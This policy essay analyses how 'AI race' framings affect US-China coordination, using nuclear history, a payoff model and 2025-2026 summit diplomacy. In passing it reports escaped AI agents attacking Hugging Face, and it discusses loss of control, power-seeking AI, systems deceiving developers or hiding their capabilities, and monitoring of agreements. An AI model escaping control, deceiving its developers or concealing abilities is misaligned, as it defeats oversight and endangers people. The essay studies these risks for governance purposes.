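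Fear and experts' access to leaders are not enough to displace a dominant framing, as one failed attempt shows. Between 1944 and 1951, a period Hatz covers, governments seriously considered putting nuclear technology under international control. People had just seen what the bomb could do, and scientists such as Niels Bohr could speak directly to Roosevelt and Churchill. The attempt still failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw the American proposal, the Baruch Plan, as a way to make America's lead permanent.

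People can also draw different conclusions from the same frightening fact. Knopf separates learning what nuclear weapons do from deciding what policy follows. People who agreed about how destructive the weapons were still disagreed about whether to abolish them, make deterrence more stable or seek superiority. In September 2026, Trump took warnings about AI as a reason to seek superiority.

In these cases, information was effective for correcting claims about who was ahead, but changing policy usually took something more, such as a tied Senate vote or a million people protesting in the streets. The rival framing could also affect policy without persuading its opponents, if they had their own reasons to accept a limit.

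### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI differs, partly because it shows which policies would not transfer. The same applies to framings. Three differences between the nuclear case and AI are especially important.

In 1961 the US government owned the missiles and the satellite photographs, so one official speech could replace the story that America was behind. No official has that much control over the AI race story, because private companies build the most advanced AI and make their own claims about their models and their rivals. Companies also had an interest in the Soviet threat, however. On the JFK Library panel, Gene Poteat, who had worked on missile guidance at Bell Laboratories before joining the CIA, remembered that people in the industry truly believed the Soviets were ahead. They were working on Air Force contracts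 and had no independent information.

AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles. Once satellites could photograph the Soviet Union, analysts could look for launchers, and they found only a handful. A photograph of a data centre reveals something about its computing power but not what its models can do, and benchmarks cover only the models and abilities people have tested. A secret AI project would be particularly hard to disprove, and worried officials could again treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. But anyone can download and test many of China's best models, so researchers can check some claims about released models more easily than their predecessors could check claims about Soviet missiles.

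The biggest difference between missile defence and AI may be commercial value. Missile defence systems had no buyers outside government, and limiting them saved money. President Johnson first sought a treaty partly to avoid the cost of building them, and the savings also appealed to Soviet leaders. People who cared only about the budget could therefore support restraint. A limit on AI would cost companies sales and deprive customers of useful products, so fewer people would have a financial reason to support it. Commercial value can also weaken a national race framing, because companies want foreign customers. Nvidia's case for selling chips to China is an example, but it is a case for more trade in AI and would do little to slow its development.

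## What do these framings do to international coordination?

Race talk can make an agreement between the United States and China harder to reach, even if neither country is racing yet. But it doesn't rule agreement out. In September 2026, Trump declared that whoever wins AI wins, and in the same month he and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

### How talk of a race could start one

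People began to worry about talk of an AI race almost as soon as it started. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the language of a race as a risk separate from any actual race. They accepted that the language reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a limited pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. To encourage collaboration, they also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI.

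The two risks are connected because talk of a race can help cause one. If American officials keep saying the two countries are racing, Chinese officials may conclude that the United States will build as fast as it can regardless of what China does, and they may speed up to avoid being left behind. That would reinforce the cycle Liu and Widder describe, even if nobody lied or wanted a race.

This works only if Chinese officials take the talk seriously, instead of dismissing it as American domestic politics, and if racing is their best response to a rival who races.

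### A game for two states

Suppose each state can either race or hold back, and neither knows what the other will choose. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

| Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best when both hold back, because both get safer AI. A state that races alone gains a lead but takes risks to get it. If both race, both take those risks and neither gains much of a lead. A state that holds back alone falls behind.

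If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect:

- from holding back: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
- from racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is the better choice only if p is above 2/3. At 75 percent confidence, restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75. At 60 percent, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. If hostile speeches lowered the state's confidence from 75 to 60 percent, it would race, even though it would still prefer that neither side did. Its rival would see this and race too. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman think states face.

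Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner would dominate the world. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any p. Even a state that is certain its rival will hold back gets 5 from racing and only 4 from restraint. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the rival no longer makes restraint the better choice.

### Less trust, or a bigger prize?

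The race framing can therefore make agreement less likely. Saying that China is determined to win lowers trust in China, and saying that the winner takes everything makes the prize look bigger. Even a prize too small to create a prisoner's dilemma can make restraint harder. If racing alone is worth 3.5, a state has to be 80 percent sure that its rival will hold back, instead of 67 percent, before it does the same. The framing can also make defeat look worse. With the original prize, if holding back alone is worth −4 instead of 0, the required confidence rises from 67 percent to about 86.

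Diplomats can build trust by meeting regularly and keeping small promises, but this doesn't change how much officials think their country would gain by winning the AI race. To change that, someone has to persuade them that a lead in AI would not bring a decisive strategic advantage. The diffusion framing might help because it has no single finish line.

States can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if it is repeated, because a state that cheats can expect retaliation in later rounds. This deterrent is missing from the race-to-AGI story, in which the winner would dominate all its rivals and have no reason to fear retaliation.

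The game leaves out a lot, including that governments can race in one area and hold back in another, and that companies make many of the decisions. Nobody has measured p, either. Polling on whether Americans expect China to keep an AI agreement suggests far less trust than the game requires, but officials make the decision, and they may be better informed than the public.

### Three risks of racing

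In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues argue that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race to superintelligence. They name three risks: a country could lose the race, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of the AI.

The possibility of losing is a good reason not to start a race but a poor reason to drop out of one, since a country that stops while its rival continues is even more likely to lose.

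War could start in several ways. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Because AI is so hard to count, each side might also enter a confrontation expecting to win, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and the United States and China could already fight over it.

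Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a country would deliberately attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. They think an attack would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

Loss of control is the most important of the three because it would hurt the winner as well as the loser. In a race, developers have less time for safety research, more reason to keep secrets and more temptation to loosen restraints. The least cautious developer could decide the outcome for everyone. The likelihood of losing control is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but AI that seeks power might still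 fail to get it.

A shared fear of losing control of AI can make restraint easier even if the two countries trust each other no more than before. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, but there is some chance that the racer loses control of its AI, an outcome worth 0. If that chance is above 20 percent, racing alone is worth less than the 4 from mutual restraint, so restraint can again be the better choice. At 40 percent, racing alone is worth 3 and mutual racing 1.2, so restraint is better for a state that is more than about 55 percent sure its rival will hold back.

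But both governments have to believe the warning and think that losing control would be at least as bad as losing to the other country. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The three fear that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit chance of losing control. In the game, a 10 percent chance would reduce the payoff from racing alone to 4.5, so a state would still race.

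### Could a lead make agreement easier?

Aschenbrenner replies that a strong American lead would allow time for safety work and give Washington the power to negotiate a deal. In the game, a rival that is certain to lose expects a payoff closer to 0 from mutual racing, instead of 2, so even a modest offer looks attractive.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that events would go so smoothly. For that to happen, China would have to watch the United States approach superintelligence without attacking it, then either accept American terms or lose a conflict without inflicting more losses than Washington could bear. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power inside the United States. They also object that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would do what people want, so the administration would be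 unlikely to use an American lead to work on alignment.

That last objection applies to one administration, and a later one might behave differently. The risk of an attack is a harder objection to answer, because a rival has more reason to strike early the more decisive the lead looks. A smaller lead would provoke a rival less, but it would also give the leader less time.

The diplomacy of 2025 and 2026 is not a good test of Aschenbrenner's plan, because he wanted the United States to make an offer only when its victory was certain, and it was ahead by only a few months. Bessent said in June 2026 that China was willing to talk because America was ahead, but he had an obvious interest in thinking so, and China had also joined official AI talks with the Biden administration in Geneva in May 2024.

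### Paris and Shanghai, 2025

The Paris AI summit of February 2025 seems to fit the theory that race talk prevents cooperation. Three weeks after Trump's order on AI dominance, the United States refused to sign a joint declaration that China signed.

However, Britain also refused to sign. Its government complained that the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. A country could evidently reject the text without thinking of AI as a race. The declaration was also not binding, so the loss from the refusal was mainly symbolic.

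In Shanghai that July, Samm Sacks heard a complaint that the AI Action Plan had undercut Chinese advocates of safety guardrails. The theory would predict this if the plan lowered trust, and the race framing may have done its damage inside China. But one remark isn't enough to show how Chinese officials reacted.

China responded publicly by sounding more cooperative. Three days after the American plan came out, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the Shanghai conference. Chinese officials must have prepared the proposal earlier, so it was not simply a reply, but the American plan made it easier for Beijing to present itself as the reasonable side. That may have helped Beijing more than race talk of its own would have.

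### The September 2026 summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold formal talks on AI. When Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and an incident channel that some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent had focused on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

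The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and it named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Chinese announcement, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, still used "AI", calling the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and saying the channel was for "AI incidents".

Neither government explained what would count as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Those alerts would cover an AI system attacking a power grid. They might not cover a system that deceived its developers in a laboratory, though that might be a better early warning.

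The White House also set a limit on where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". His objection is more about sovereignty than about a race. An administration that dislikes international bodies would probably oppose one for AI even if China were far behind.

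CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. Such communication could reduce the danger of war that Rendall and colleagues describe, even if the AI dialogue achieves nothing.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

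The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. On 16 November, the day of the restrictions, reporters asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. She answered that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026). American cooperation with friendly countries can look to Beijing like part of the race.

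Chip restrictions have mixed effects on the two-state game. They make it harder for China to win by racing, so Washington takes less risk in relying on a Chinese promise of restraint. But they also give Chinese officials a reason to think the United States is racing, whatever its diplomats say. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, that left the dispute over chips unresolved.

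After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That day he said he would not allow strong regulation intended to control or suppress AI. These positions are compatible if he wants a few understandings with China but no worldwide rules.

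The agreement on military decisions that Bessent announced the next day sounded firmer, but he described its scope in two ways. In the interview that AsiaOne reports, he first said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, then only "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small border clash would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

Xinhua's account of the meeting reports only Xi's general call for coordination on safety and for human control. It doesn't mention minimum guardrails or military decisions. The leaders may well have agreed on more, since governments often leave things out of such accounts. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither country has explained how the military agreement would work.

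### Has the dialogue met?

China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI during the trade talks just before the September summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the "next round" would be in November.

It is less clear whether that next round took place. The Russian state agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reports that Bessent told an American audience on 10 November that work on a new round had begun, but he may have meant preparations. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that it had happened. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen touched on AI, but it could not replace detailed talks between officials.

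The summit left many of those details open. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone close to the Chinese negotiators who said that there was very little time in September and that both countries planned to take up specific problems in November.

The first dialogue took place within the trade negotiations. Officials there were already meeting regularly, so they could add AI to the agenda quickly. But if the trade truce is not renewed when it expires in January 2027, the AI talks could stop too. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss trade and AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

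### Did the language change before the diplomacy?

If framings drive diplomacy, American officials should have started to sound more cooperative before they agreed to cooperate. Mostly they did not.

| Step | What American officials had been saying | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: US rejects the Paris declaration | America must keep its global AI dominance | Distrust of global governance |
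| May 2026: leaders agree to hold AI talks | The real threat to AI safety is another country setting the standard | A wider effort to improve relations and trade |
| September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | "Nothing else would matter" if China won | An attack by escaped AI agents, and company leaders' calls for a slowdown |
| November 2026: reported agreement on military decisions | The two countries face shared risks | The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons |

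Only the November agreement followed a clear change in official language, and that change came after Trump had committed the government to talks. The new framing was probably more a result of diplomacy than a cause of it.

Outside government, the language did change first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Two days later, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the summit agenda. A cooperation framing may therefore have influenced what the leaders discussed without changing how Trump talked. But the leaders had agreed in May, before either event, to hold AI talks, so the fear can better explain the urgency of the talks than the decision to hold them.

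Recent framings may have had little to do with the November agreement. Biden and Xi made a similar agreement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, the same month a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Leaders can make this kind of promise at the height of a race because none of them wants a machine to start a war by mistake.

Four events involving the same two countries are too few to prove much, but they suggest that governments can cooperate while they talk about winning. The two governments did not agree to any real limits on AI development, so race talk may still prevent such limits.

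### What rivals can agree on

An agreement to warn each other about AI incidents is the easiest kind for rivals to reach because nobody has to slow down. If a swarm of escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the US government had ordered the attack. A prompt, believable warning could stop the accident from becoming a confrontation, which matters most when rivals already expect the worst of each other.

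Countries have less reason to report accidents whose effects stay within their borders. A warning might reveal a new ability, embarrass a leading company or give the rival an argument for tighter restrictions. A government could also describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so warnings would need to include evidence. Yuyuan Tantian wants rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and consequences for countries that don't report. The White House may not accept consequences because it is worried about global governance. A shared list of serious incidents would be a more realistic start, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had not even said publicly who would staff the channel.

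Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if other efforts fail, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. They note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A country can also publish safety findings without waiting for an agreement.

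AI safety methods are harder to separate from performance than a lock is from a bomb. A training method that makes a model more obedient may also make it a better product or a better weapon. Officials who see a race will worry about giving such methods to China, and Bessent already describes Chinese models as dangerous. The safest methods to share are probably those that reveal little about how to build a stronger model, such as ways to detect that an AI system is hiding what it can do.

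Rules for companies would require more political change. In Caixin, Abiri, the law professor who criticises the race argument against regulation, suggests the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. But the Trump administration has avoided mandatory licensing at home, so it can hardly promise Beijing that American companies will pass tests it does not require. Yuyuan Tantian reports that Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggested California could move first and build trust while the federal government moves more slowly. The state can regulate companies that do business there, but it cannot make a treaty with China.

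Binding limits on how capable AI may become are the hardest form of coordination, and they depend most on how big officials think the prize is. If officials think racing alone is worth 5, an agreement needs more than a promise. It needs inspections that catch cheating early. Suppose inspectors discover a secret project halfway through, and the other state then starts racing too. The cheat gets the average of 5 and 2, or 3.5, and the state it deceived gets the average of 0 and 2, or 1. Restraint is again the better choice if each state is at least two-thirds sure that the other will hold back. Inspections that worked this well would undo the damage done by the bigger prize, though each state would still need some trust in the other.

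Inspections would not help if the project was nearly finished when inspectors found it, or if a short lead was enough to win. Rendall and colleagues also ask whether states would accept such close monitoring. They expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors who count large data centres would miss. But they suggest that AI could help to monitor agreements.
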